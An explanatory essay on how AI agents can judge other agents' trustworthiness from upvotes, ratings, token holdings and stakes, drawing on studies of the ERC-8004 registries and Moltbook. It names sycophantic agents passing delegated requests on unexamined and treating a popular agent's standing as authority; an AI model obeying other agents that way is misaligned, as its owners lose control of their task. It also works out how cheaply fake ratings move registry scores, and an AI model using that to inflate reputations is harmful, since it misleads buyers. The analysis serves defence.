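# How AI agents should weigh reputation and popularity signals from other agents

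## Trustworthiness and the signals that stand in for it

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that takes actions such as posting, paying or calling tools on someone's behalf. Agents increasingly deal with other agents that neither they nor their owners know. To choose among them, an agent can look at which ones other agents upvote, rate highly, follow or pay.

Suppose a farm cooperative's agent is planning the week's harvest and needs hourly rainfall readings for a valley where the cooperative has no gauge. Several strangers sell them. One seller has 2,300 upvotes on a social site, an average rating of 4.8 out of 5 from 40 buyers, a wallet holding $200,000 in tokens, and a $500 bond that it loses if a buyer proves the readings false. Even if all these figures are genuine, the agent still has to work out how much they bear on whether tomorrow's readings will be right.

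Such choices now come up in several places. Moltbook is a Reddit-style discussion site whose users are AI agents, and *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analysed the activity of about 185,000 of them. Agents can also list themselves in public blockchain registries that follow Ethereum's *ERC-8004* standard. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted more than 170,000 registrations in these registries by mid-May 2026. The x402 protocol lets software pay for a web resource as part of requesting it. The Agentic AI Foundation's *402 Payment Required* (2026) explains how sellers can use x402 to charge for a single tool call, and the news site TFTC reports that the exchange Coinbase launched a marketplace of x402 services in April 2026. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has said the company hopes to connect billions of its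 Muse agents in one network (Yildirim, 2026, *Zuckerberg Wants To Build A Giant Online Network Of AI Agents*).

The payment figures show how a count can mislead. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026) traced 198.9 million x402 settlements worth about $52.7 million, or some 26 cents each, and found that most of the volume did not come from agents. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) warns against treating the number of settlements as a measure of adoption, because an interested party can manufacture settlements.

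### Trustworthy for what

Trustworthiness is how likely an agent is to do a given task competently and honestly when another relies on it. The definition includes the task because an agent can be good at one task and bad at another. The rainfall seller, for example, may be excellent on rain but useless on soil moisture. *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (2017), by the philosopher Onora O'Neill and the banker James Bardrick, argues that people should aim for well-placed trust and well-placed mistrust rather than simply more trust, which requires judging honesty, competence and reliability "in specific, relevant matters". The cognitive scientists Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone also tie trust to a task. In their theory, summarised in *Can LLMs Reason About Trust?* (Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues, 2025), a trustor believes that a trustee is both able and willing to perform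 a particular action that serves a goal. *TrustFlow* (2026), a proposal for ranking agents, points out a practical consequence, which is that a single score cannot represent an agent that is expert in some fields and not in others.

For an agent that sells a service, trustworthiness has three parts: competence, honesty and continued control by the same party.

Competence is the ability to do the job, which here means having working gauges and reporting their readings accurately. Honesty is doing the job as promised even when cheating would pay. An honest seller passes on real readings instead of inventing plausible ones, and keeps the cooperative's harvest plans to itself. A seller can easily have one quality without the other, and dishonesty can take buyers longer to detect. An incompetent seller's rainfall figures will look wrong within days, but a skilled fraud can collect good ratings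 for months.

An agent's honesty also depends on how much it could gain by cheating. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models reputation as a kind of capital. A good reputation attracts larger jobs, which increase what an agent can take by cheating once and starting again under a new identity. In the model, the agent compares that gain with the future income it would lose. Honesty in a ten-cent job is therefore weak evidence of honesty in a ten-thousand-dollar job, particularly where new identities are easy to create and no identifiable person answers for the old one.

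Continued control means that the party that earned the record is still the one answering requests. Buyers have to check this with software, though rarely with a plumber. An ERC-8004 identity is a token that its owner can transfer, along with the feedback attached to it. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal on an Ethereum research forum, would forbid such transfers, so that nobody could sell an identity "to a successor that did not earn it". An owner could still hand over the secret key that controls the identity, or keep the identity and replace the language model behind it. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends that an identity include the operator, the service address, the model or software version, the wallet's authority, the permitted tasks and the evidence of past behaviour, not just a name or a wallet address. Even then, the same party may start to behave differently, which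 is why *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence* (2014) treats trust as a prediction about future service that an agent must keep updating.

### What each signal is

The cooperative's agent cannot observe any of these three parts directly, only signals that stand in for them. Everyday language does not clearly distinguish between those signals.

| Term | Meaning | In the rainfall case |
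|---|---|---|
| Engagement | What other agents do in response to an agent, such as upvotes, comments, follows and downloads | One upvote |
| Popularity | The total engagement an agent or item has received, whatever the reasons for it | 2,300 upvotes |
| Track record | The results of past dealings, as observed or as reported by those who took part | How often the readings were right for the 40 buyers |
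| Reputation | A shared estimate of an agent's conduct, compiled from the reports of others | The 4.8 average |
| Endorsement | Any act by which one agent vouches for another, including a rating, a vote or a repeated payment | A buyer who renews every month |
| Token holdings | Units of a cryptocurrency that an agent or its owner controls, which may carry voting power | The $200,000 balance |
| Stake | An asset locked up as a bond, which its owner forfeits in part or whole ("slashing") if someone proves misconduct | The $500 bond |
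| Influence | The power to change what other agents believe or do | Other farms' agents buying the feed because this seller recommends it |

Any of the other items in the table can give an agent influence, and so can an accident such as being listed first in a directory. An agent's influence is therefore weak evidence of its trustworthiness unless one knows where the influence came from.

Popularity and reputation are easy to confuse because both appear as a number beside a name. An upvote may reward a good joke about the weather, while a rating is at least supposed to describe a purchase. Writers also use "reputation" in different ways. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, uses it to mean the public, verifiable history of an agent's reliability, while Debnath and colleagues use it to mean a group's shared opinion. History and opinion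 can differ, since buyers may give five stars to rainfall figures they never compared with a gauge.

Two sellers with the same score can also have very different amounts of history. Gatta and colleagues therefore distinguish a reputation's level from its maturity, which is the amount of observable evidence behind it. A 4.8 from 40 buyers and a 4.8 from 4,000 have the same level, but the second is based on a hundred times as many reports.

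A large token balance shows that its owner has money, which they may have earned by good service, inherited or stolen. Some designers try to keep money and reputation separate by rule. In *AgentCity* (2026), a proposed system of government for agent economies, an agent cannot buy, trade or transfer reputation, and commercial success does not directly raise it. Unlike an ordinary balance, a stake is money that its owner can lose by misbehaving.

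### How far a signal should move a belief

A signal is evidence of trustworthiness if it turns up more often among trustworthy agents than among untrustworthy ones. The likelihood ratio measures by how much. It is the share of trustworthy agents that show the signal, divided by the share of untrustworthy agents that show it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, is then a single multiplication, provided one writes the belief as odds:

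odds after seeing the signal = odds before × likelihood ratio

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the cooperative's agent starts out 70% confident that the seller is trustworthy, which is odds of 70 to 30, or 2.33. Suppose also that 60% of trustworthy sellers are popular and 40% of untrustworthy ones are. The likelihood ratio is 60/40 = 1.5. Learning that the seller is popular raises the odds to 2.33 × 1.5 = 3.5, which is a probability of 3.5/4.5, or about 78%. If the seller were unpopular, the ratio would be 40/60, and the agent's confidence would drop to about 61%.

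So popularity in this example is real evidence, and it raises the belief by eight percentage points. The size of the count matters only through its effect on the ratio. If 95% of honest sellers and 95% of dishonest ones have ratings above 4.5, then a rating above 4.5 has a ratio of 1 and should leave the belief unchanged, however impressive the rating looks.

The ratio also depends on the trait in question and on the population of sellers. The same 2,300 upvotes might be three times as likely for a competent seller as for an incompetent one, because incompetent sellers rarely attract a following, and carry no information about honesty. Estimating the ratio requires taking agents whose conduct is known by other means and counting how often those with and without the trait show the signal.

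### Authentic, informative, strong enough

Arguments about whether to rely on a signal often conflate three questions: whether it is authentic, whether it is informative about the trait the buyer needs, and whether it is strong enough for the decision.

A signal is authentic if it is what it appears to be: 2,300 separate agents cast the upvotes, the raters bought the feed, or the seller locked up the bond. Forgery makes a signal less informative by lowering its likelihood ratio. If dishonest sellers can forge upvotes at will, they will display them at least as often as honest sellers do, and the ratio falls to 1 or below. Ruling out forgery only restores the genuine signal's ratio, which may itself be close to 1. The Ethereum standard's security notes describe a similar limit. Cryptography can tie a registration file to its agent, but it cannot guarantee that the advertised capabilities are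 "functional and non-malicious".

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario that is useful for testing whether an authentic signal is informative. One robot asks another to do a job for a fee. To judge whether the fee is fair, the second robot pays an online agent for a summary of market conditions. The agent backs its claim to know the market with verifiable evidence of how much information it has traded. That evidence supports the claim of wide coverage, but it gives much less reason to think that the agent will report what it knows without slanting it towards whichever side pays more.

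O'Neill's example of misplaced trust is the financier Bernie Madoff, who defrauded hundreds of people of billions of dollars and got away with it for almost two decades. Many of his clients were real and satisfied, since the scheme paid out to those who asked for their money. Their endorsements would have passed any check for forgery, but they were almost no evidence that he was honest, because an honest manager with steady returns would have had the same satisfied clients.

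A genuine track record can still mislead if it covers the wrong tasks. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero point out that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk work. Its record is then accurate but gives little evidence of how it would handle a hard job.

Xiong and colleagues list four conditions that a score must meet to serve as a trust signal among adversaries. The records behind it must measure the same thing on the same scale. A few hostile inputs must not be able to move it arbitrarily. Each record must reflect a real interaction, and manipulation must be unprofitable. These requirements are sensible, and the paper presents them as necessary, but they are not sufficient, because an average response time could meet all four and still have a likelihood ratio of 1 for honesty.

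How strong a signal must be depends on the stakes. Suppose good readings would gain the cooperative an amount *G*, bad readings would cost it an amount *L*, and doing without them changes nothing. Relying on the seller is worthwhile on average when the odds that it is trustworthy exceed *L*/*G*. If a good forecast saves $100 and a bad one costs $300, the odds must exceed 3. The agent's starting odds of 2.33 are too low, but popularity raises them to 3.5, so the upvotes rightly change the decision. If a bad forecast would instead ruin a $2,000 crop, the odds must exceed 20, which means confidence above 95%. To get there from 70%, the agent would need a signal with a likelihood ratio of about 8.6, far above popularity's 1.5.

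Tomašev and colleagues similarly define trust as a private threshold that depends on context, so an agent with a high reputation may still fail the threshold for a high-stakes task. The Ethereum standard also calls for security in proportion to the value at risk, which is low for ordering a pizza and high for medical diagnosis. *AgentValve* (2026) observes that if a buyer skips this step and turns a reputation score directly into a payment, it may put an arbitrarily large sum at risk, because nothing in the score limits the amount.

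A buyer can also reduce *L* without changing its belief. For example, it might buy a single day's readings and check them against a neighbour's gauge before ordering more. *Trust Without Trusting* (2026) cites a taxonomy by Hu and Rong that lists six bases for trust between agents: reputation, stake, brief, claim, proof and constraint. The cooperative's agent has much less need to know what other agents think of the seller when proof of the work is easy to get or tight constraints keep the possible harm small.

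### Evidence and authority

The discussion so far has treated another agent's standing as evidence. An agent can also treat that standing as authority, a reason to comply instead of making its own assessment.

Suppose the popular rainfall seller recommends that every farm in the valley delay its harvest until Friday. If an agent treats the seller's standing as evidence, it will consider the advice somewhat more likely to be sound, but a satellite forecast or a delivery contract due on Wednesday can still outweigh it. One way to tell whether the agent is instead treating the standing as authority, and letting it settle the matter, is to ask whether anything it could learn about this harvest would change its choice.

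Authority can legitimately come from delegation or prior agreement. The agent must follow the cooperative's instructions because the cooperative owns the task and delegated it. Token holders may vote on a protocol's fees because its users accepted that rule when they joined. Neither kind of authority makes the rainfall data more accurate, and no number of upvotes gives a stranger permission to direct the cooperative's money.

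Tomašev and colleagues borrow two ideas from research on human organisations to describe how the confusion does harm. An "authority gradient", a term from aviation, is a gap in experience or rank so large that the junior party stops voicing concerns. A "zone of indifference" is the range of instructions that someone who accepts an authority carries out without thinking them over. Tomašev and colleagues expect both among AI agents, partly because language models tend to be sycophantic and to follow whatever instruction they receive. When one agent delegates to a second and the second to a third, each may pass the request along without examining it, so that a small misunderstanding at the start reaches the last agent uncorrected. They propose building in some friction, so that an agent stops to question a request that breaks no rule but looks ambiguous in context.

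An agent can still reasonably follow a good source nearly all the time. If past checks show that a specialist is right in 98 cases out of 100, the agent has reason to go along with it on the evidence alone, and an outside observer might not be able to tell this from obedience. The two differ in the rare case where the agent has strong evidence to the contrary, such as a gauge in its own field filling with rain while the specialist reports a dry afternoon.

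## Sybil resistance: ruling out fake identities

The rainfall seller's 4.8 average comes from 40 accounts. Before weighing those ratings as evidence, the cooperative's agent needs to know whether 40 buyers wrote them or the seller wrote them all. In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many parties to multiply its influence. A system is Sybil-resistant if creating extra identities brings little or no extra influence.

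AI agents make it very easy for one person to pose as many. Moltbook had about 1.5 million registered accounts roughly two weeks after its launch. Tran (2026) reports in *Lessons from Moltbook* that the security firm Wiz accessed the site's exposed database, which linked those accounts to only 17,000 people, an average of about 88 each. Running many accounts is not an attack in itself, but 88 upvotes on such a site could be one person's opinion.

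### Why strangers cannot prove they are distinct

Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, named the problem and showed how hard it is to solve. He studied peer-to-peer networks, where a computer might store copies of a file on several strangers' machines in case one fails or cheats. The copies give no protection if those machines are all really the same one. Douceur distinguishes an entity, the party itself, from an identity, the name or cryptographic key that others see. Cryptography can show that the holder of one key signed two messages, but not that two keys have different holders.

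A computer can rely on a trusted agency, its own tests, or the word of other participants to learn whether two identities belong to different participants. Douceur asks how well the other two methods can work when no trusted agency exists.

A test for fake identities has to require something that two parties can do and one cannot, such as solving two hard puzzles within a minute or storing two large files that cannot be compressed. But some parties have far more resources than others, and a party with *ρ* times the resources of the weakest legitimate participant can pass as *ρ* participants. If a cheap phone has to be able to pass, a data centre with 10,000 times the phone's computing power can pass as 10,000 phones. Everyone also has to take the test at the same time. Otherwise an attacker can solve one puzzle, then use the same machine to solve the next under another name, and so on without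 limit. Storage is a partial exception, because the tester can keep asking for new excerpts of the stored file, but honest participants then have to fill their disks with test data.

Relying on members to vouch for newcomers makes matters worse. Suppose a network accepts any newcomer that 10 existing members vouch for. An attacker with 10 times the minimum resources can pass the test 10 times, and its 10 identities can then vouch for an unlimited number of others. If members run their tests at different times, even an attacker with minimal resources can present a different identity to each group of 10. In a network of 1,000 honest members, that gives it 100 identities.

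Douceur concludes that without a central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible except under conditions that no large network can meet in practice. He adds that many systems implicitly depend on such an authority. For example, a network that identifies machines by their internet addresses relies on the bodies that allocate those addresses, and an unrelated change to the allocation rules can remove the network's protection. His argument does not rule out making false identities harder to create, or making them useless.

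### Cheap identities and the price newcomers pay

A party can also use new identities one at a time, discarding each when its record goes bad. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyzes how this harms everyone else.

In their model, a large population pairs off at random each round, and each player either cooperates or cheats. Two cooperators get 1 each, and two cheaters get nothing. A player who cheats a cooperator gets 2, and the victim loses 1. Everyone can look up the full history of every name. Each round, new players replace a fraction *α* of the population.

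Cooperation is easy to sustain when players have permanent names. Players cooperate with everyone except those who broke the rule in the previous round, so a cheat is punished in the next one. This fails when name changes are free, because a player can cheat, collect a payoff of 2, and return the next round as a newcomer with no record of cheating.

Friedman and Resnick show that cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues". Established players cheat newcomers some of the time, and newcomers cooperate anyway to become established. A cheat who starts again as a newcomer owes the same dues, which are just large enough to cancel the gain from cheating. Online trading of cards for the game Magic worked similarly. The trader without a reputation had to send a card first and hope that the other would reciprocate.

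Dues seem unfair to honest newcomers, but Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement does appreciably better. Established players must expect to earn enough more than newcomers to make starting over unattractive, and the least wasteful way to create that gap is to transfer income from newcomers to established players. Distrusting newcomers only after a round in which somebody cheated would work if nobody made mistakes. In a large population, however, somebody misbehaves or presses the wrong key in almost every round, so newcomers would almost always be under suspicion.

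The best achievable average payoff per round is then

1 − *α*/(2 − *α*)

compared with 1 under permanent names. If a tenth of the players leave each round, the average is about 0.95, and if a fifth leave, it is about 0.89. (The proof covers values of *α* below 0.3.) Over a lifetime each player loses a little more than half of what one round of cooperation is worth. This is a modest loss for players who stay a long time and a heavy one for those who stay for only a few rounds, as many software agents may.

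The cooperative should therefore trust a rainfall seller with no history less than it trusts the average seller, even if most new sellers are honest, because sellers with bad records can pose as new ones. An honest newcomer can still earn trust, for instance by delivering a week of readings before asking for any money.

### Four defences

One defence is to require a fee, a deposit or a solved computing puzzle for each identity. Meeting the requirement shows that somebody spent money or computing time. If an account costs $5, the 40 accounts behind the seller's rating cost $200, which would deter a seller who expects to make $100 from them but not one who expects $10,000. Friedman and Resnick point out that if some participants care much less about money than others, a fee high enough to keep the rich honest will exclude the poor. A bond that the owner loses only for misconduct is easier on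 honest participants, but somebody has to decide what counts as misconduct.

Proof of personhood limits each person to one credential. Ford and Strauss proposed "pseudonym parties", in-person gatherings where each attendee receives one online persona. Friedman and Resnick describe a version in which an intermediary checks a person's identity and certifies one identifier for each community. The intermediary signs the identifier without seeing it, as if signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside, so it never learns which identifier belongs to whom. In their model, this restores the cooperation that permanent names allow, although a person could still borrow other people's credentials.

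AI agents do not fit this scheme directly. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) notes that an agent has no body to establish that it is unique, and that anyone can duplicate its capabilities at almost no cost. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore applies the limit to owners. Each person gets at most one root credential, and every agent is linked to its owner, so other agents can see when several agents belong to the same person. A buyer can then count owners instead of accounts. This approach again requires the trusted authority that Douceur said was needed, and it works only while owners remain in control of their agents. At Moltbook, Wiz could reach about 1.5 million access tokens, any of which would have let an outsider act as someone else's agent.

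A market can also accept ratings only from accounts that have paid the seller. This excludes reviewers who never dealt with the seller, provided the market checks the payment itself. But a seller can still buy its own service. Because the money returns to the seller, 40 sham purchases at $1 each cost only the transaction fees. A 5% market commission would add $2.

The last defence limits how much false accounts can achieve, without trying to identify them. In *AgentValve*, each agent extends a limited amount of credit to agents it has some reason to trust, and a payment goes through only if a chain of unused credit connects buyer to seller. Suppose honest agents have extended two credits of $10 each to a fraudster's accounts. The fraudster can then put at most $20 of honest agents' money at risk at any time, however many accounts the fraudster creates and however much credit those accounts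 extend to one another. The limit held in simulated attacks with up to 10,000 false identities. After a purchase, good or neutral feedback frees the credit for reuse, and bad feedback uses it up permanently.

The arrangement needs a starting set of agents that everyone assumes to be honest. This is hard to avoid, because no informative reputation formula that treats every identity alike is Sybil-proof. The credit limit also rises whenever the fraudster persuades an honest agent to extend more credit. *AgentValve* caps what the cooperative could lose to dishonest sellers, but it provides no evidence that this seller's rainfall readings are right.

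### The ERC-8004 registries in practice

The registries that follow the ERC-8004 standard serve an open market for agents, and they launched with none of these defences in force. Ethereum's published draft of the standard required an agent to authorise each client before the client could leave feedback, though its security notes state that "Sybil attacks are still possible". The contracts that went live dropped this requirement. They bar only an agent's owner and operators from rating it, so an owner can get round the rule by opening a new wallet.

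Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and feedback event on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base blockchains from the launch of the registries in early 2026 to 13 May. They also collected the files these records point to, the transaction fees and the related x402 payments. The standard also provides for a registry of independent checks on agents' work, but nobody had launched one on these chains.

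| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
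| Rated agents with no feedback left after cleaning | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Feedback with no payment proof or task link | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of moving a score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Xiong and colleagues looked for Sybils by tracing who first funded each reviewer's wallet. A new wallet needs some of the blockchain's own currency to pay transaction fees, and somebody has to send it. They found the account that sent each reviewer's first funds, then the account that first funded that one, and so on back to a root. Reviewers with the same root form a cluster, which the study treats as a possible coordinated campaign. The method also groups reviewers on two chains if the same address funded them. It excludes funding from smart contracts, which are programs on the blockchain that may serve many unrelated users.

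Removing the flagged feedback mainly left most rated agents on BNB Smart Chain and Base with no reputation at all. Among agents that kept some feedback, the flagged ratings had raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by about 9 on BNB Smart Chain. The flagged reviewers on Ethereum, who may have been manipulators, also appear to have been selective. They had rated 81% of the rated agents with a valid registration file and a declared service, compared with 26% of all rated agents. Flagged reviewers on Base rated nearly every rated agent, including 98.5% of those with no registration file, which looks more like an automated script working through a list than an effort to sell any particular service.

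Shared funding is a heuristic that can flag innocent reviewers. If an exchange pays withdrawals from an ordinary account, the rule would link all the customers who funded a new wallet that way. It would also link all the users of a platform that gives each new user a few cents for fees. Following the chain back through several funders makes these false links more likely, because two strangers need to share only one earlier funder. The rule can also miss real campaigns. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets through a smart contract, which puts them outside the main rule. Each wallet gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of the wallets never made another transaction.

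The percentages are therefore better evidence that coordination is widespread than that any one reviewer took part in it. The largest clusters also behave in ways that would be unlikely for independent customers. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with a common funder wrote 21,863 records, about three-quarters of all the feedback on that chain, and 73% of those records gave the same score of 70.

### Four conditions for a usable score

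Xiong and colleagues test the registries against their four conditions for a trust signal: commensurability, robustness, groundedness and economic soundness. The registries fail all four, and three of the failures would remain even if every reviewer were a different person.

The numbers in an average should be commensurable, meaning that they measure the same thing on the same scale. ERC-8004 lets reviewers attach any label to any number. Some reviewers rate out of 5 and others out of 100, sometimes under the same label. Of the 764 values above 100 on Base, 730 were revenue figures. An agent that averages a 4 out of 5 with an 86 out of 100 gets 45, even though both ratings were high.

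A score is robust only if a few hostile ratings cannot move it arbitrarily far. The registries' built-in summary is a plain mean, and the contract accepts values as large as 10³⁸. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its score to zero.

Capping ratings at a maximum removes that attack but leaves a slower one. Suppose an agent has *n* ratings with average *m*, and an attacker adds *k* ratings at the maximum *v*. The new average is (*nm* + *kv*)/(*n* + *k*). Setting this equal to a threshold *τ* and solving for *k* gives

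*k* = *n*(*τ* − *m*)/(*v* − *τ*), rounded up.

If an agent has 7 ratings averaging 84 out of 100 and a buyer requires 90, the formula gives 7 × 6/10 = 4.2, so the attacker needs 5 top ratings. At Base's median fee, all 5 cost a little over one cent. A rival rainfall seller with 40 honest ratings averaging 4.5 out of 5 could match the cooperative's 4.8-rated seller by adding 40 × 0.3/0.2 = 60 top ratings, for about 16 cents.

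Most agents in the registries have so few ratings that the attack is even easier. On each chain, the median agent needed only one top rating to reach 90, and between 68% and 88% of agents needed five or fewer. Xiong and colleagues recommend replacing the mean with a median or a trimmed mean. To control a median, an attacker has to supply about half of the ratings, which is hard when an agent has 1,552 of them but very easy when it has 2.

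Groundedness requires that each rating reflect a real dealing between reviewer and agent. Almost no feedback declared a payment or a task. Reviewers might have paid without attaching a receipt, so Xiong and colleagues looked for any payment by a Base reviewer, to anyone, in the form that x402 uses for the dollar-backed token USDC. Only 6.2% of reviewers had made one. The rest might still have used a free service or paid in some other way, so this does not prove that they had no dealings with the agents they rated. On Base, 92.6% of the records with a declared payment proof came from flagged reviewers, the same share as among records with no evidence, because the registry never checks that the proof is real.

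A reputation score is economically sound only if manipulating it costs more than the manipulator can gain. To estimate what was at stake, Xiong and colleagues added up the payments they could trace to individual agents on Base. Agents with at least one such payment had received a median of $0.70 and a mean of $16.74. The median agent's receipts were 259 times the median attack cost of $0.0027. Past receipts are only a rough guide to what a fraudster could take, and the totals leave out payments through shared wallets or escrow. Still, almost any gain would cover the cost of an attack this cheap.

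To address these failures, Xiong and colleagues propose that the registry fix a unit and range for each label, require evidence of a real interaction, make the cost of influencing a score grow with the value at stake, and cap the contribution of each owner or funding cluster. The number of agent identities in blockchain-based markets keeps growing, and *AgentValve* puts it at more than 550,000 by October 2026.

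### What a passed test leaves open

Suppose the registries adopted all these repairs and the rainfall seller's ratings passed. The cooperative's agent would then know that 40 different people stood behind the ratings, or at least that somebody had paid for 40 identities. It would not know whether the raters were honest, informed or independent of one another. The seller might have refunded a tenth of the price to every buyer who left five stars. Those buyers would be real people who had paid, so a test for false identities would not flag them. The test also would not detect whether any of the 40 owned a rain gauge, or whether 39 of them had copied the first buyer's rating.

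Suppose a weather company runs 1,000 agents, openly declares that it owns them all, and has each one rate the seller. None of these identities is fake, but if the market's only test is a fee for each identity, the company can pay it 1,000 times and get 1,000 votes. The market can limit the company to one vote by grouping agents by owner.

For judging honesty, the company's 1,000 agents should count as about one source. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that the company has a secret deal to praise the seller whatever its readings are like, and that otherwise its agents report truthfully and without error. A good seller would then be certain to get praise from all 1,000 agents, and a bad one would have a 10% chance of it. The likelihood ratio of unanimous praise is therefore 1/0.1 = 10, the same as if the company had a single agent. If the agents occasionally made independent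 mistakes, adding more of them would raise the ratio for a favourable majority towards 10, but never above it. In the error-free case, unanimous praise from two unconnected companies, each with the same 10% risk, would have a ratio of 1/0.1² = 100.

Capping each owner's influence protects a score from manipulation, but it can also discard measurements the cooperative would want. The company's agents might be in 1,000 different fields, each comparing the seller's rain readings with its own gauge. If the cooperative has good reason to trust the company, those are 1,000 useful comparisons, and counting the company once could discard most of them.

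Suppose that 1,000 unrelated people each own one agent, and all the agents run the same language model. They would pass every test described here, because they have different owners, separate funds and genuine receipts, and bribing one owner does not affect the rest. But if each agent formed its opinion by reading the seller's sales page, their 1,000 ratings would contain little more information than one careful reading of that page, because a misleading sentence that fools one agent will probably fool the others.

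Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, uses the term "epistemic Sybil" for a report that adds no information to those already received, regardless of who sends it. He tested the effect of repetition by having a small language model read memos about invented companies and estimate their revenue. He then combined the estimates as if each were independent and calculated a range that should have contained the true figure 95% of the time. The range contained the true figure in 94% of cases with one report, but in only 26% with 32 reports on the same memo, because it had become too narrow.

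The same experiment shows why 1,000 agents that share a model are not equivalent to one agent. When Bara combined 16 reports based on 16 independent memos, the range contained the truth in about 93% of cases, even though the same model had read all the memos. So if each of the 1,000 owners' agents had bought readings and compared them with its own gauge, their combined ratings could be far more informative than a single rating, though they would still share any errors the model makes consistently.

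*Toward Web 4.0* suggests that a registry might establish an agent's uniqueness by a fingerprint of its model, a statement from its operator, or staked collateral. The registry could count the 1,000 owners as one agent if it used model fingerprints, and the weather company as one if it used operators' statements. If it used collateral, it could count each group as 1,000, provided the group could afford the stakes. The cooperative could not learn from any of these counts how many gauges anyone had checked.

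## Popularity from genuine engagement

Suppose that 2,300 different agents with 2,300 different owners upvoted the rainfall seller, and that the seller paid none of them. The best case for treating this popularity as evidence of trustworthiness has four premises:

1. Each agent considered what it was voting on and chose to approve.
2. It could observe the quality of the seller's work.
3. It would have withheld or withdrawn its support if the seller had behaved badly.
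4. The quality it observed is the one the cooperative needs, namely accurate readings from an honest source.

If all four are true, an upvote is a short favourable report from someone who looked at what they upvoted. Popular agents also get more scrutiny. Thousands of other agents have had a chance to catch a popular agent that cheats, while an obscure one can keep cheating unobserved.

Popularity from genuine engagement is better evidence of some things than others. A restaurant's regulars chose to go there, have tasted the food, would stop coming if it got worse, and want the same thing as a new customer, a good dinner. Their presence is good evidence about the food but much weaker evidence about the state of the kitchen, which they have never seen. Whether popularity among AI agents is good evidence depends on how they give approval, and most of what is known about that comes from Moltbook.

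### Votes and karma on Moltbook

On Moltbook, which opened in late January 2026, agents post in topic communities, comment on one another's posts, and vote posts and comments up or down. Each agent has a running score called karma. An upvote adds one point and a downvote takes one away (Wieczorek, 2026, *How do AI agents talk about science and research?*).

The site is still running, but with far less activity than at its peak. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, whose data go up to 6 October 2026, found about 10,000 new posts a day. Weekly active agents had fallen to less than a tenth of the roughly 124,000 at launch, and only a few tens of new agents were joining in each day. Ting, Minetaki and colleagues (2026) report in *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* that Meta has acquired the site.

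*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), by a group mostly at the University of Passau, is the most detailed study of voting there. Its dataset contains 1.3 million posts, 6.7 million comments and more than 108,000 agent profiles from the platform's first 40 days.

| | Posts | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Upvotes | 3,156,630 | 851,483 |
| Downvotes | 19,340 | 1,084 |
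| Average upvotes per item | 2.40 | 0.13 |
| Share with no upvotes | 53.9% | 97.3% |

### Whether an upvote is a choice

Moltbook's agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program. An owner installs a Moltbook add-on that tells the agent to fetch an instruction file from the site every 30 minutes and follow it. Zerhoudi and colleagues recovered 41 old copies of the site's instruction files from the Wayback Machine, found six changes, and compared the agents' behaviour before and after each one.

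When the site capped what new agents could do in their first 24 hours, their average number of actions in that period fell from 33 to 4. When a redesigned file included an instruction not to post just because some time had passed, daily posts fell by 48%. For the first month, upvoting was only advice in a reference document, not a step in the file that agents executed. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that agents follow the checklist and mostly ignore advice, which would explain why they comment so much and vote so little.

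The evidence for this is weaker for votes than for posts. The redesign, around 1 March, also included an instruction to "upvote every post or comment you genuinely enjoy". Afterwards, the share of comments with an upvote rose from 4.4% to 4.8%, but the share of posts with one fell from 62.5% to 60.9%. Only four days of data follow the change, and the sudden drop in posting could have affected both figures.

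Owners also influence how their agents vote. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes the configuration files in which owners set an agent's beliefs, personality and patterns of engagement. If an owner has told an agent to support anything about open-source software, the agent's upvote on such a post reflects a preference the owner had before the post was written.

A vote that an agent was told to cast can still carry information if the agent distinguishes good work from bad, just as a critic assigned to review a play still decides whether to praise it. Agents' comments give some reason to doubt that they make this distinction. Zerhoudi and colleagues ran a classifier over the comments and found no argumentative connection to the earlier message in 64.6% of cases, though the exact share is uncertain because the classifier was trained on human debates and may misread agents. The median wait for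 a first comment, on posts that drew any, was 55 seconds, but this is weak evidence because a language model can read and answer a post in seconds.

### What upvotes go with

Zerhoudi and colleagues find that a post's upvotes have almost no correlation with its word count (0.063) or with whether it contains a link (0.018). They take this as a sign that votes do not reflect quality, but length and links are poor measures of quality. By this test, a concise, correct post with many upvotes would count as evidence that votes do not reflect quality. Upvotes correlate more strongly with the number of comments (0.317), perhaps partly because upvoted posts rank higher in the feed and more agents see them.

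An author's standing predicts a post's upvotes better than the length of its discussion does. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia used authors' karma, followers and related counts to predict the upvotes on about 1.6 million posts. These measures explained 25% of the variation, compared with 16% for discussion length. Authors with high standing may write better posts, or other agents may see their posts more often.

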